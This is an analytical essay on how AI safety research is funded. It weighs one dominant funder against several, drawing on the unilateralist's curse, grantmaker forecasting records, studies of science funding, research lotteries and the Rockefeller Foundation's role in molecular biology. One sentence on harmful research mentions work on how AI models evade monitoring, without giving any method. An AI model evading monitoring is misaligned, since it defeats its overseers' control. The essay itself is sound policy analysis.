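Coefficient's technical safety team tripled its staff in a year and made about three times as many grants. Its giving rose from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025, with only three grant investigators at the end of that period. According to Mendel, the team thought its grants did about as much good per dollar as before. If that is right, many good projects were still unfunded, and more specialists would have found more of them. But the team was judging its own work, and better AI models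 were making safety research more productive during that time anyway.

Coefficient Giving has a longer list of successes, including early support for Redwood Research, Epoch AI, and Cybench, a set of hacking tests that developers and government institutes use to evaluate new models. MATS, another early grantee, reports that over 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety and security. But it admits only 4–7% of applicants, so many of those alumni might have entered the field without it. Comparing them with applicants whom MATS narrowly rejected would give a better idea of what the program added.

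Almost all of this evidence comes from people trying to recruit grantmakers or donors. Hazell, Mendel and Muehlhauser were urging readers to become grantmakers, and Coefficient published its list to attract donors. They know the grants better than anyone, but they are unlikely to describe failures when recruiting. Hazell also says that many of the most impressive successes are too sensitive to publish, and acknowledges that readers have to take his word for them.

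Mendel's hiring can also support the opposite conclusion. He was the only candidate still under consideration, and if he had refused the job, researchers in theory and interpretability would have had a harder time getting grants from the funder that controlled most of the field's money. One job offer should not matter that much to a research area, and it would have mattered less if other large funders had employed their own specialists.

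### The unilateralist's curse

Another argument for limiting the number of independent funders is that a harmful project needs only one of them to say yes. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes situations in which several people can each act alone and all want what is best for everyone. A harmful action will still happen if one of them misjudges it. In 1859 the Australian landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits, saying they could do little harm. Many people could have done the same, but it took only one, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

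Suppose N funders judge a harmful project independently, and each has a probability p of wrongly backing it. The probability that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If five funders each have an independent 10% chance of mistakenly funding a project, the chance that it gets money is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%, compared with 10% if there is only one funder.

A good project is more likely to be funded when several funders judge it independently. If each of five funders has a 60% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the chance that all five reject it is only 7.8% (0.6^5).

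| Who decides | Harmful project gets money | Good project gets nothing |
|---|---|---|
| One funder | 10% | 60% |
| Any one of five independent funders | 41% | 7.8% |
| A majority vote of those five | 0.9% | 68% |
| Any one of five funders who always agree | 10% | 60% |

Both effects disappear if the funders always agree, because five funders who always reach the same verdict make the same mistakes as one. If they share a verdict half the time and judge independently the other half, the harmful project gets funded 25% of the time and the good one gets nothing 34% of the time. AI safety funders are probably somewhere between full agreement and full independence, since they hire from the same community but disagree about a lot.

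Whether five funders are better than one depends on how bad the harmful projects are. Moving from one funder to five independent ones raises a good project's chance of getting money by 52 percentage points and a harmful project's chance by 31. Five funders therefore do more good overall unless the harmful projects would together do more than 1.7 times as much harm as the good ones would do good. If one project in ten is harmful and the other nine are equally good, the harmful one would have to do about 15 times as much harm as each good one does good for a single funder to be better.

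In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) considered the conditions that favor independent decisions to be the more plausible ones for ordinary economic projects. AI safety could be an exception if a few proposals carry a small risk of catastrophe.

Concentration is also a poor remedy for the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues consider a rule under which the tallest person in the group decides. This removes the bias towards action but leaves everyone exposed to that person's errors. A majority vote is much safer, as the table shows, although it also stops most good projects under these assumptions. Independent funders can also demand a higher estimated value before they back a project. In one version of the model, four people who can each act alone do best if they act only when their estimate of the project's value exceeds zero by about the size of a typical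 error.

Funders could consult each other, or even vote, on proposals that might do serious harm, and decide independently on everything else. That would give them much of the protection of a vote where they need it, while good but unpopular research would still have several funders to apply to.

Consulting each other on everything would make funders think more alike. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that employers or lenders who all use the same algorithm to choose among applicants can make worse choices as a group, even if that algorithm is more accurate than what each would use alone. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) replies that a single evaluator can match or beat separate ones if it combines all the information they would have had.

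One large funder could in principle do as well as five, but only if it gathered several independent opinions before deciding. SFF comes close to this with its recommenders, whereas the person who approves a typical grant at Coefficient relies heavily on a single investigator's report.

It is also unclear whether the curse has done much harm in practice. Bostrom and colleagues concede that a lot of progress came from mavericks whom most of their contemporaries would have stopped, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds its reply on this concession. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones. That is possible, and the same caveat applies to Karnofsky's examples of philanthropic hits.

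### Which AI safety work can do harm

If a project in theoretical alignment fails, usually all that is lost is some money and a few years of someone's career. So the unilateralist's curse hardly matters for such work, and the main danger is that every funder turns down a good idea.

Other kinds of work carry larger risks. A study of how AI models could help someone make a pathogen may show an attacker how to use them for that purpose, and a paper on how models evade monitoring could help someone build a model that does. Research that makes AI systems more reliable may also make them more profitable and speed up their development. A clumsy political campaign can turn a party against a policy for years, which hurts every group working for that policy.

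A dominant funder can make these mistakes too. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, made the field's most disputed grant, $30 million to OpenAI. In the discussion under *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, one commenter said the grant looked terrible in hindsight and called for a public account of what had gone wrong. Even if the grant's defenders are right that it did little harm, its size shows another problem with concentration. A large funder can make a bigger single mistake than small funders can, though small funders may make more mistakes in total.

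Merging funders would also do little to stop a harmful project if many other people could pay for it. Suppose there are 20 rich donors besides the five funders, each with the same 10% chance of backing the project. If all 25 decide independently, the project is funded 93% of the time. If the five funders merge into one, that falls only to 89%. As more employees of AI companies become rich, publishing clear warnings about dangerous kinds of work will probably protect the field better than having few professional funders.

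### How would anyone know the grants had worked?

Expertise usually comes from practice with feedback, and AI safety grantmakers get little feedback because they can't measure how much a grant reduced the risk of catastrophe.

The best hard evidence on Open Philanthropy's judgment is its own check of its staff's forecasts. Grant investigators often write down predictions, such as a 70% chance that a grantee will reach a certain milestone within a year. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) analyzed the 743 predictions, out of 2,850, that staff had scored as true or false.

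The analysis uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 70% forecast that comes true scores 0.3², or 0.09. Perfect forecasts score 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy's staff did only a little better, at 0.217. Untrained participants in the first year of a forecasting tournament scored 0.21, though on different questions.

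The staff were fairly good at judging how confident to be. Events they thought 60% likely happened roughly 60% of the time. They were much worse at telling which events would happen. Predictions they made with 90% confidence or more came true only slightly more than half the time, but there were just eight of those.

Prieto points out that staff typically made these predictions in seconds or minutes, so the results may understate how well grantmakers can predict with more effort. But the person who made a prediction usually also scored it, which could make the results look better than they are. The forecasts also cover all of Open Philanthropy's causes, including farm animal welfare. Some are about whether Open Philanthropy will want to renew a grant, which tests whether staff can predict their own organization's opinion.

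Most importantly, an investigator could predict every milestone correctly and still fund the wrong work. Hits-based giving makes this hard to detect because even a good funder expects most of its grants to fail. Suppose one in 10 grants from an excellent funder is a hit, compared with one in 20 from a mediocre funder. Ten grants from the excellent funder would include no hits 35% of the time. Telling the two funders apart with reasonable confidence would take about 430 grants from each, even if everyone agreed on what counts as a hit.

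Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, proposed a study to count the hits and offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry it out. Coefficient has made hundreds of AI grants since 2015, which may now be enough for a rough count. Outside judges would have to score the projects, preferably without knowing who funded each one. Experiments on expert review in science funding give some idea of how much these judges would agree.

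For now, confidence in expert grantmakers rests mainly on their own accounts and on a few famous grantees. That is a reason to hesitate before giving any one group of them most of the money. Because feedback is poor, a funder with a blind spot can repeat the same mistake for years, and a rival who sees the problem differently may be the only one in a position to correct it.

In a comment on Mendel's post, one critic says Coefficient has such a blind spot. The critic believes that most of its grantmakers lack a detailed understanding of the hardest parts of alignment, and so mostly fail to fund the work that people with that understanding think would help. After three calls with Coefficient's staff, the critic concluded that the organization could fund such work if it hired the right person. The critic sent Coefficient about ten names, but many of those people didn't want to give up research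 for a full-time grantmaking job.

### Is the shortage a reason for concentration or a result of it?

If good grantmakers are rare, it makes some sense to keep them together. When Coefficient had three technical grant investigators, splitting them among three funders would have left each funder with one investigator and nobody to cover the other two's specialties. New funders would also probably start by hiring from Coefficient, which would spread the same people more thinly.

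But some of the shortage comes from how the dominant funder hires. In May 2026, Muehlhauser wrote that Coefficient had extended a deadline because too few people had applied. According to a rejection email that a commenter later quoted, more than 1,500 people had applied for the same roles. Muehlhauser says that Coefficient keeps a high hiring bar, partly because managers' time is scarce, and that it often hires fewer people than it planned.

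Meeting this high bar doesn't always take long experience. Muehlhauser also says four people his team hired during or soon after their studies moved large sums within 18 months. A reader pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. If recent graduates can learn the work that quickly, talented people outside the usual circles might be able to as well. But the email said successful candidates tended to have had meaningful exposure to AI safety, biosecurity or a related field, which is hard to get when there are so few employers.

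Even so, the high hiring bar may be correct. Muehlhauser says that when Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, the money usually waits in an account for another year, so the loss is only the value lost by waiting. If waiting a year makes the money 20% less useful, a weaker recruit is worth hiring only if their grants are at least 80% as good as the ones the money would otherwise fund later. They would have to be better than that to justify a manager's time. Somebody who thinks transformative AI is two years away should expect waiting to lose more value, and so accept weaker recruits.

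Marcus Abramovitch, another commenter on Muehlhauser's post, doubted that the shortage was real. With about 1,400 people working on AI safety and 50 grantmakers, there would be 28 people, or roughly three organizations, for each grantmaker. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that a better comparison would include everyone who could work in the field with funding. But that group has no clear limit, so the comparison could justify almost any number of grantmakers.

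In the same discussion, Aaron Scher argued that the dispute depends on whether funders are good at creating new organizations. If money is plentiful but strong applicants are scarce, more people to read applications won't help much. More grantmakers would help if they could turn ideas into successful projects, but Scher had not seen evidence that this works well enough. The examples in the funders' posts don't settle the question, because Theorem and MATS both began with people who came to the funder.

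Smaller organizations can also design projects. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* is a call for proposals, run with Macroscopic, on what countries other than the United States and China can do to make AI safer. It offers around $10 million, with a decision promised within eight weeks. Hazell was due to join Astralis after leaving Coefficient, which suggests that experience gained at a dominant funder can spread to other funders. However, people who learned the job in the same place may also have the same blind spots.

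The job can also be divided so that no one has to be good at all of it. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, invites proposals from people who don't intend to carry them out, and pays $10,000 for each one it publishes. It then looks for funders and someone to lead the project. A funder mainly has to judge whether the proposed leader can do the work, which takes less technical knowledge than inventing the project.

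Coefficient could test how much of the shortage is due to its own hiring bar. It could give 20 people it had narrowly rejected $250,000 each to grant, and ask outside judges to compare the results with those of small grants made by its staff. The experiment would cost $5 million, or about 0.5% of what Coefficient expects to give to AI safety in 2026. If the rejected candidates did nearly as well, Coefficient could hire more of them, and donors considering a second large funder would have less reason to fear that they couldn't staff it.

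## What studies of science funding show about diversity and risk

Studies of science funding give better evidence about how to pay researchers than about how many funders a field should have. Scientists seem to take more risks when their support is long and secure, and expert reviewers tend to give lower scores to very novel proposals. But none of the main studies compares a field with one large funder to a similar field with several, so they can settle only parts of the argument about AI safety funding.

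Most of the evidence comes from American biomedicine, because the National Institutes of Health (NIH) records who applied for funding, how reviewers scored them and what they later published. The NIH is the main funder in its field, but it has more than two dozen institutes and well over a hundred review panels, so many separate groups judge applications.

### Can money change what scientists study?

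A funder that wants to move established scientists to new topics has to pay a lot. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied NIH calls for proposals that set money aside for particular topics. Some calls began with requests from Congress, and others with NIH staff who had noticed gaps in what they were funding. Myers measured how similar each call was to each scientist's earlier papers and looked at who applied, using about 20 million scientist-call pairs.

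Scientists mostly applied to calls that were close to their past work. Myers estimates that they needed about four times as much expected funding to move one standard deviation further away. For a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys, testing a dengue vaccine in the same animals would be a close next project, and working on a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be about average in distance. The virologist would be equally willing to take on the dengue project or the HIV-relative project with four times the expected funding.

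In most versions of the model, similarity to past work mattered three to nine times as much as budget size, with both measured in standard deviations. The effect is strongest among the closest matches. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a scientist in the top 1% for similarity to a call responded about 100 times as strongly as one at the 80th percentile.

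A dominant funder of AI safety may have more influence over research agendas than this suggests. A scientist who disliked an NIH call could apply to the ordinary open competitions, where applicants choose their own topics. Someone whose agenda Coefficient Giving rejects has much less money to apply for elsewhere, so the pressure to switch is greater. Funders can also change a field by choosing among people whose interests already differ. Myers found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may have more than made up for the grants' extra cost.

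The source of research funding can matter as well as the amount. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) examined about 18,000 people who worked on research grants at 22 American universities between 2001 and 2017. It compared researchers in narrow fields where total federal funding had temporarily fallen by at least 40% with researchers whose fields had no such cuts.

Affected researchers lost about 14% of their overall funding and published about 15% fewer papers. The lost papers tended to be more basic and more highly cited. Researchers also became much less likely to found a technology company, but their chance of being named on a patent roughly doubled. In fields that received any private money, private funding rose by 29%.

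Babina and colleagues think the change of funder explains much of this. Federal grants usually leave researchers free to publish or commercialize their results, while companies often claim rights to them. Of the patents owned by private companies, more than 40% belonged to the company that had funded the research, compared with the 1.6% expected from random matching.

Philanthropy plays roughly the same role in AI safety as the federal government does in that study. If Coefficient left and AI companies replaced part of its money, the field might keep many of its researchers but publish less of their work. The comparison is imperfect because a company may publish safety research it does not want to patent. However, the company could still delay an embarrassing result or steer researchers towards problems in its own products.

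The departure of a dominant funder can also do lasting damage. The US Department of Defense was one of the largest funders of university research between 1945 and 1970, and the most important one in engineering and the physical sciences. By the mid-1970s, political pressure had reduced its funding by nearly two thirds. *Retreating from Science*, a working paper on the cuts, reports that universities afterwards had fewer scientists, trained fewer PhD students and produced less research. Early-career scientists who had Defense Department money in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many went to industry.

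Other funders evidently did not replace all the lost funding. The worsening academic job market in those years would not by itself explain why scientists with Defense Department money left more often than their peers. For AI safety, this is better evidence about fragility than the sudden collapse of FTX, because it covers a field for years after its largest funder withdrew.

### What makes researchers take risks

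The best-known comparison is between funding from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute and standard grants from the NIH. The institute, a private foundation, funds scientists for several years and lets them choose their projects. It expects some early failures and gives investigators time to wind down if it does not renew their funding. A standard NIH grant was usually shorter, paid for a specified project, and depended more on results at renewal.

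Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 similarly accomplished winners of early-career prizes who relied mainly on NIH funding. After adjusting for the scientists' earlier records, their paper, *Incentives and Creativity*, estimated that a Howard Hughes appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. Howard Hughes investigators also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited work from before the appointment.

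One would expect people who take bigger risks to produce more hits and more flops. But the institute did not choose its investigators at random. It may have recognized promise that didn't yet show in their publications, and it gave them prestige and money as well as time. The study therefore can't show how much each of these factors contributed.

It does show that one rich foundation can support unusual work without dividing its money among other funders. But the foundation still decides who gets the freedom to do that work, so a scientist whose approach it considers hopeless gains nothing from the generous terms it gives others.

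Longer grants alone may not be enough to encourage risk-taking. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) surveyed a nationally representative sample of academic researchers, describing to each a hypothetical grant with randomly varied features. A longer grant made tenured professors more willing to take risks but had no such effect on researchers without tenure, who may expect to need publishable results before the grant ends. Longer and larger grants made researchers care less about speed, which suggests that scientists race one another partly to secure funding.

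The survey recorded what people said they would do, and real applicants may behave differently. But few AI safety researchers outside universities have anything like tenure, so a funder that wants them to try something likely to fail may have to offer a longer grant and also promise to support their salaries if the project fails.

### How reviewers treat new ideas

Researchers won't propose risky work if they expect reviewers to reject it. *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) describes a common criticism that public funders such as the NIH prefer small, safe advances to more radical projects.

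Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran a grant competition at a medical school to test how experts respond to novelty. They randomly assigned 15 of 150 proposals to each of 142 expert reviewers, which produced 2,130 scores. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, perhaps because they could see more of the faults.

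Because the assignment was random, the second result can't be explained by specialists receiving worse proposals. The result on novelty is harder to interpret, because very novel proposals may really have been worse on average and the experiment did not track which projects succeeded.

The finding about specialists can be reconciled with Coefficient's experience of funding more theory and interpretability after it hired Mendel. The reviewers in the experiment only scored the proposals they were given, while a grantmaker also looks for proposals and argues for them. A specialist may have higher standards than a generalist and still approve more grants, because the generalist misses good projects or can't make a case for them.

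Reviewers also often disagree with each other. Pier and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications under conditions modelled on a real panel. Scores for the same application were no more similar than scores for different applications. The NIH had eventually funded all 25, and the reviewers might have agreed more if the set had included weak applications.

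This is a problem for any attempt to count AI safety's hits by asking outside judges. If the correlation between two judges' scores is r, the reliability of the average of k judges is:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If judges' scores correlate at 0.2, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.56 for the average of five judges, and it takes 16 judges to reach 0.8. A funder with three grant investigators cannot get 16 independent judgments from its own staff. Even 16 judges might share a blind spot, and the resulting agreement would raise the calculated reliability.

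A mix of reviewers may help funders. *Beyond feasibility filters* (2026) concludes from a field experiment that varied expertise among evaluators helps an organization recognize innovations that are both novel and feasible. In the experiment, 354 evaluators assessed 101 designs submitted to a NASA contest for a robotic arm. But engineers can build a robotic arm and test it, while AI safety reviewers often have to judge methods for controlling systems that don't exist yet. Adding other kinds of experts might therefore produce more disagreement without showing who is right.

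### When a dominant scientist dies

Dominance can discourage rivals even when nobody intends it to. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined what happened to the subfields of eminent life scientists after they died early, and compared them with the subfields of similar eminent scientists who were still alive. Early deaths are useful for this comparison because they usually have little to do with whether the scientist's ideas were running out.

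After a star scientist died, their collaborators published much less in the subfield. Other scientists published more, by 8.6% on average in an earlier version of the study, which covered 452 deaths. The additional papers drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to be highly cited.

Few of the stars were editing journals or sitting on NIH panels when they died, so they probably had not been personally blocking most of their rivals. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a famous scientist in the scientist's own subfield. But Azoulay and colleagues also found that intellectual, social and resource barriers could keep outsiders out after a star's death, and that outsiders entered mainly where they met less hostility. This suggests that a star's allies can protect a subfield for some time.

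This resembles the caution that Cremer and Kemp described in AI safety, but it can't show that dependence on a funder causes it.

When a star scientist dies, the NIH's money is still available to other researchers. If Coefficient closed, its money would disappear, leaving outsiders with little funding to enter the field. A closer parallel would be if the program officer responsible for a research area left and a successor took over the same budget. Researchers could use Coefficient's grant records to check whether more new grantees appear after such a change.

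### Concentration among recipients

Many studies of "funding concentration" examine how evenly money is divided among scientists rather than how many funders there are. If one foundation gives $1 million to each of 100 laboratories, the money is divided evenly among recipients but all comes from a single funder. If ten foundations each give $10 million to the same laboratory, there are many funders but only one recipient.

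Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019), in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, screened 3,567 articles and examined 92 closely. Most of the arguments they found were for spreading money among more scientists. Many of the empirical studies found that as grants got larger, output stopped rising proportionally or stopped rising at all.

The review gives donors a reason to ask whether the last $10 million of a very large grant would do more good if it were split among several smaller groups. It does not show that having more funders would improve results, since they might all give to the same groups, as several already do to FAR.AI. A laboratory that tests advanced AI models may also need a minimum amount of computing power to do anything useful, and average returns across science are little help in estimating that minimum.

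This kind of overlap can be missed in a single funder's records. Madsen and Aagaard point out in *Concentration of Danish research funding on individual researchers and research topics* that many studies have documented concentration at individual funders, but few have looked at a whole funding system. The same is true in AI safety, where someone would have to combine the funders' lists to find the share of total funding that goes to the ten largest grantees.

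Early success also attracts more money. Thijs Bol and colleagues compared applicants for an early-career grant in the Netherlands who scored just above and just below the cutoff, and so were about equally good. Over the next eight years, those just below won half as much grant money as those just above, according to The Scientist's *Study: Winning an Early-Career Research Grant Begets More Funding*. The unsuccessful applicants applied for fewer other grants, which partly explains the gap.

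A narrow rejection may improve some researchers' later work. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared NIH applicants who narrowly missed funding with similar applicants who narrowly won it. The near misses were more likely to disappear from the NIH system, but those who stayed published more highly cited papers than the narrow winners. The study's checks suggest that the loss of weaker applicants can explain only part of this difference. The setback may also have made those who stayed work harder or choose better projects.

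Both results give a dominant funder a reason to be careful with people it narrowly rejects. A young researcher turned down by the only large funder may take the rejection as the field's verdict, even if the decision was close to random. Telling applicants that they narrowly missed, and who else might be interested, would take very little effort.

More competition for grants can leave scientists less time for research. In Statecraft's *What's wrong with NIH grants*, a former NIH official recalls that about 60% of applications were funded in the late 1940s and 1950s, and calls the present system dangerously competitive. If each application takes 100 hours, scientists spend an average of 167 hours applying per successful grant when 60% succeed, and 500 hours when 20% do. A field that replaced one funder with ten, each with its own forms and a low success rate, could lose a lot of research time.

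Rapid growth in funding also creates problems. Congress roughly doubled the NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003, then stopped increasing it. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that laboratories hired many more graduate students and postdocs during the expansion, who later competed for too few independent positions. AI safety giving by Manifund's 13 funders is expected to more than triple in 2026. If it then levels off, recent fellows and junior staff will probably bear much of the burden, as their counterparts did in biomedicine.

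### Why a field should pursue several approaches

Philosophers of science have built models of how a community should divide its efforts. The models clarify when diversity helps and what its downsides are, but they can't show how real funders behave.

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), Philip Kitcher pointed out that what is best for a community can differ from what looks best to each scientist in it. Suppose ten teams can work on two approaches to a problem. Approach A has an 80% chance of success if all ten teams work on it and a 75% chance if seven do. Approach B has a 40% chance if the other three work on it. Each team would choose A if asked which approach is more promising. But if the two approaches succeed or fail independently, splitting the teams gives a 1 − (0.25 × 0.6), or 85%, chance that at least one works, compared with 80% if all ten choose A.

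Kitcher concluded that selfish scientists may divide the work better than selfless ones. If all ten teams pursue A and are equally likely to get the credit, each has an 8% chance of it. If one team switches to B, its chance rises to perhaps 20%, so the desire for credit spreads the teams across A and B.

In a field where almost everyone needs a grant, a team can switch to B only if a funder agrees. A single funder could choose the seven-to-three split, and effective altruists' habit of favoring neglected work pushes it in that direction. But the split depends on the funder's estimate of B. If the funder wrongly thinks that three teams on B would have only a 10% chance of success, the split seems to give a 77.5% chance overall, less than the 80% from putting everyone on A, so it will fund all ten teams on A. With several funders who make different errors, at least one is more likely to back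 B.

Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) describes how a community can abandon a good idea too early. In his model, scientists repeatedly choose between two methods without knowing which is better. Each sees other scientists' results and uses the method that currently looks better. If the better method happens to do poorly in its first few trials, everyone may drop it, and nobody then collects the evidence that would have corrected the mistake.

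Zollman's example is the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Most doctors dropped it after a large study in 1954 failed to find the bacteria, and Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it only in the 1980s. In the model, a community is less likely to drop a correct idea too early if results spread slowly or if some scientists are stubborn, because someone keeps testing the unpopular method for longer. If results spread slowly and the scientists are also very stubborn, they can take too long to agree.

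*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that restricting communication between scientists helps only when the problem is hard, meaning that there are few scientists, little data, or only a small difference between the methods. AI safety fits that description better than most sciences because it has few researchers and weak evidence about which agendas will work on much more capable systems. That strengthens the case for continuing to fund an agenda after disappointing early results, but it doesn't help a funder choose which of many disappointing agendas to continue.

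### A model of one central funder

Avin (2017), in *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, asked what happens when a central body decides who can do research. The simulation works roughly as follows:

1. A map represents every possible project. The height of each point is the importance of what a researcher would learn there. Similar projects are close together, so important topics form hills.
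2. Researchers start at random points, each with a grant that lasts for a fixed time.
3. When a grant ends, the importance of the finished project counts towards the community's total. In some versions, the discovery also lowers the value of that point, since nobody gains much by repeating it, and may change the value of others.
4. The researcher moves uphill to the best nearby project and applies again, in competition with newcomers who propose projects at random points on the map.
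5. The funder chooses among the applicants. Under peer review, it can judge only projects near places that someone has already explored, and it funds the highest of them. Under a lottery, it draws names.

On large maps, funding methods that included a lottery did significantly better than peer review. Peer review kept sending researchers up hills that everyone knew about, while the lottery sometimes put a researcher at the foot of an undiscovered hill. Random grants waste more money on small maps because there is less left to discover.

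*Is lottery a better way of resource distribution than baseline funding* compares lotteries with baseline funding, in which every researcher gets some basic support. Lotteries may help because they fund projects that reviewers can't judge or don't like, rather than because they use chance. Baseline funding could also support those projects, without leaving most researchers with nothing.

A simpler calculation shows how deadlines affect the result. Suppose a lottery grant replaces an ordinary project worth 4 units. The grant usually produces nothing, but occasionally it opens up a new area where each later project is worth 4 units, 3 more than in a worn-out area. The table gives the expected gain from one lottery grant, which is worthwhile only if that gain exceeds 4 units.

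| Chance of opening a new area | Time for 20 later projects | Time for 10 | Time for 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 10% | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 12 | 6 | 3 |

If the lottery grant has a 10% chance of opening a new area, it is worthwhile with time for 20 later projects but not with time for only ten. With time for only five, even a 20% chance isn't enough. Someone who expects transformative AI in two years should therefore explore less than someone who expects it in twenty, unless the familiar approaches are very unlikely to work. If an ordinary project were worth only 1 unit because the known areas were exhausted, the grant would be worthwhile even with a 10% chance and time for five projects.

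### Lotteries in practice

Some funders already use lotteries, usually after reviewers have removed weak applications. The Health Research Council of New Zealand introduced its Explorer Grants in 2013, and the Volkswagen Foundation and another New Zealand program added random selection in 2017 (Avin 2018, *Mavericks and Lotteries*). All three wanted to encourage novel ideas. The British Academy began awarding some small grants by lottery in 2022, and Nature's *When the best decision is no decision* (2026) reports that more funders have begun using lotteries to choose among proposals that reviewers can't separate.

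The argument for a partial lottery is that reviewers can recognize weak proposals but struggle to rank good ones. *Big Names or Big Ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) analyzed more than 130,000 NIH-funded grants and found that a review score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalyzed the data and found that scores predicted results poorly among applications in the top fifth. Nintil's *Fund people, not projects IV* similarly concludes that peer review does substantially better than chance, especially at predicting the most influential papers, but leaves much of the variation unexplained.

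So a full lottery would waste some information, while a partial one might lose very little. In a survey of 126 applicants to the New Zealand council, Liu and colleagues (2020) found that 63% considered a lottery acceptable for Explorer Grants and 25% did not. Most of the published evidence on lotteries is about who applies and whether they think the process is fair. It does not yet show that lotteries lead to better discoveries.

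Awarding grants by lottery could eventually provide much better evidence about funding in general. Winners and losers of a fair draw differ only by luck, so any later difference between large groups shows what the grants achieved. Most claims about AI safety grants lack such a comparison. A funder with 200 acceptable applications for small grants and money for 100 could draw names, then compare the two groups' work after two years.

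### How much carries over to AI safety

Of the findings about science funding, the difficulty of redirecting scientists probably applies least to AI safety. Biomedical researchers often own equipment that costs more than $100,000 and have spent years learning a specialty. Many AI safety researchers are young and can rent the computing they need, so they may be able to change topics more easily. Students who have not yet chosen a topic have almost nothing to give up. If so, funders have the most influence over AI safety research through the training programs they support and the mentors those programs choose.

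When university scientists lost Defense Department money, many went to industry, usually to companies that were not the subject of their research. An AI safety researcher who loses a grant, however, may well take a job at one of the AI companies that outside groups are supposed to check. The number of working researchers could then stay the same while fewer of them are free to criticize those companies.

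Citations are a reasonable measure of success in biomedicine, where a widely used result has usually helped other scientists. In AI safety, a paper can be widely cited because it makes AI systems more capable, and some of the most useful policy work is never published. An increase in highly cited papers after a funder took more risks would therefore not show whether the risks were worth taking. Some novel projects could also do serious harm, so an AI safety funder would have to screen out dangerous proposals before any lottery.

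AI safety's small size also limits what can be learned about funding it. The study of star scientists could detect an 8.6% change because it averaged over 452 deaths. AI safety has perhaps a few thousand researchers and a handful of research areas, and in some of those areas only a few dozen people could apply for funding. A funder there could ask nearly all of them what they would do with more money, and would learn more from their answers than from a model or a lottery with ten entrants.

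## What happened to fields shaped by one private patron

Molecular biology, the behavioral approach to politics, and law and economics all survived when the foundations that had helped build them stopped funding them. By then, universities or governments were paying for much of the work. But private patrons also kept eugenics research going for more than 30 years. Unlike the best statistical studies of science funding, these histories have no comparison groups, so they can show how a dominant patron helps or harms a field but not how often this happens.

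### The Rockefeller Foundation and molecular biology

Before the Second World War, private foundations were the most important patrons of American academic science. Government and industry spent more on science, but they mostly did the research themselves. Kohler's *The Management of Science* uses the Rockefeller Foundation's archives to explain how one foundation officer came to shape a whole area of biology.

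In the 1920s the Rockefeller boards tried not to tell scientists what to study. They gave universities buildings and endowments, and let committees of scientists award the fellowships. One board gave 98% of its American natural science money to nine institutions, but those institutions decided how to use it. By the middle of the decade, universities had outgrown the Rockefeller Foundation's fixed endowment, and the foundation could no longer influence all of academic science. It chose to concentrate on narrower areas, where the same money would have more effect. A reorganization in 1928, led by the lawyer Raymond Fosdick, gave each division head wide power to choose those areas.

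The choice of molecular biology depended a lot on chance. Herman Spoehr, a plant physiologist who took over the natural sciences division in 1930, wanted to support the basic science behind agriculture and forestry. He resigned within a year, and the foundation's president hired an old colleague, the mathematician Warren Weaver, to replace him. Weaver first proposed a broad program that included mathematics, physics and earth science. The president cut most of it, and the trustees soon dropped earth science too. That left Weaver's plan to study living things with the tools of physics and chemistry, which he named "molecular biology" in 1938.

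Weaver's usual grant was about $6,700 a year for three years, often for physical scientists and biologists working together. A project had to fit the plan, however interesting. He relied on outside committees at first, but as he gained confidence he began finding scientists and choosing projects himself, much as Coefficient Giving's staff now do. By the end of 1934 he had chosen 39 projects, 16 of them in biochemistry and biophysics. The program paid for some of the first American ultracentrifuges, which separate large molecules by spinning them, and for the use of isotopes to trace chemicals through the body. The Rockefeller Archive Center also lists Linus Pauling's work on chemical bonds and George Beadle and Edward Tatum's work on how genes govern metabolism.

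Other research received less support. The foundation ended its unrestricted research grants to universities and cut back fellowships in mathematics, physical science and medicine. Weaver gave almost nothing to the older leaders of American biochemistry and thought outsiders were doing the most promising work in their field. He also declined to build up biophysics, which had few departments or permanent jobs and would have needed new professorships and laboratories. Instead, he recommended it to a new foundation as a subject for donors with faith and patience.

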